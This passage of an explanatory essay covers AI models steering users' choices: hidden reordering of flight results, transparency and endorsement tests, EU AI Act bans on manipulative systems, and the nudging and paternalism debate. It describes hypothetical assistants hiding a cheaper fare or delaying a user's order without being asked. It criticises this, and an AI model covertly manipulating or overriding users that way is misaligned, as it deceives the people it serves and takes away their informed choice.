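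Hidden reordering works by controlling what the traveller notices. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some visitors hotels in random order. A hotel's position affected whether people clicked on it, but not whether they booked it after clicking. A traveller who never sees the $420 fare can't weigh it, however careful they are.

The assistant's good intentions don't make this third case acceptable. The traveller can't correct a wrong guess about their tastes without knowing the assistant has made one, and can't tell a well-meant reordering from a paid one. Sorting by total journey time would be fine if the traveller were told about it. Transparency is therefore the first test to apply, because people need it to apply the other two, but passing it isn't enough.

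The endorsement test can also fail. Someone who took the direct flight may approve of the influence because they are content with the flight and never learned what the alternative was like. Approval given beforehand, like Ruth's in March, is better evidence.

### What EU law prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since 2 February 2025. Under Article 5(1)(a), a system is prohibited if it meets all of these conditions:

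- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

A company can break the rule without intending to distort behaviour, because having that effect is enough. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely. That list does not include ordinary biases such as anchoring.

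The significant-harm requirement leaves out most everyday steering. Hiding the $420 fare might meet the first three conditions, but a $45 loss would hardly count as significant. A system that hid safer investments from someone investing their life savings could well meet all four. The labelled default and an accurate warning would probably fail the first condition, as neither deceives anyone. EU consumer law covers some of the steering that the harm requirement leaves out. It requires search sites to disclose when sellers have paid for a higher ranking, and stops sellers from using pre-ticked boxes to charge for extras.

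The law therefore sets a minimum standard, which an assistant can meet while still pushing users, a few dollars at a time, towards choices that benefit its maker.

### The case for and against paternalism

An assistant can pass the interest test and still be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's choice for their own good. For example, an assistant is clearly being paternalistic if it delays an order for someone who, unlike Ruth, never asked for help.

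The best-known defence of nudging comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term "nudge". They argue that some influence is unavoidable, since a list has to start with something, and that a designer may as well choose the order that leaves people better off by their own standards. Nudges leave every option available, so people who disagree can easily choose differently. The philosopher Sarah Conly goes further, arguing that people's errors are sometimes serious enough to justify removing options, as seat belt laws in effect do.

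Critics reply that a designer has to choose some order but doesn't have to choose one that steers users. The designer could let them sort by price or journey time. Critics also doubt that designers know enough to steer people well, since a default based on an average bias would be wrong for many users. Designers also have biases and commercial interests of their own. An assistant makes these problems larger, because one mistaken idea about what is good for people could affect millions of users. Steering people away from mistakes may also keep them from learning.

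The value of a default depends on how well the assistant knows the individual. Suppose an assistant preselects the $465 flight for people who will accept whatever it chooses. Those who would prefer that flight on reflection gain the equivalent of $30, and the others lose the equivalent of $45. If 60% would prefer it, the gains and losses cancel out. If the assistant knows a particular traveller well enough to be 80% sure, the default is worth 0.8 × $30 − 0.2 × $45 = $15 on average. But asking is still better if the traveller would answer reliably and values the trouble of answering at $2, because it is worth 0.8 × $30 − $2 = $22 on average.

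Governments rely on defaults partly because they can't hold a conversation with every citizen. The usual case for paternalism is weaker for an assistant, because it can talk with its user. Interfering without asking is easiest to defend when the user can't answer in time or the harm would be serious and hard to reverse. If a user is about to send their savings to a likely fraudster, the assistant should interrupt the payment and explain why, even if the user never asked for protection.
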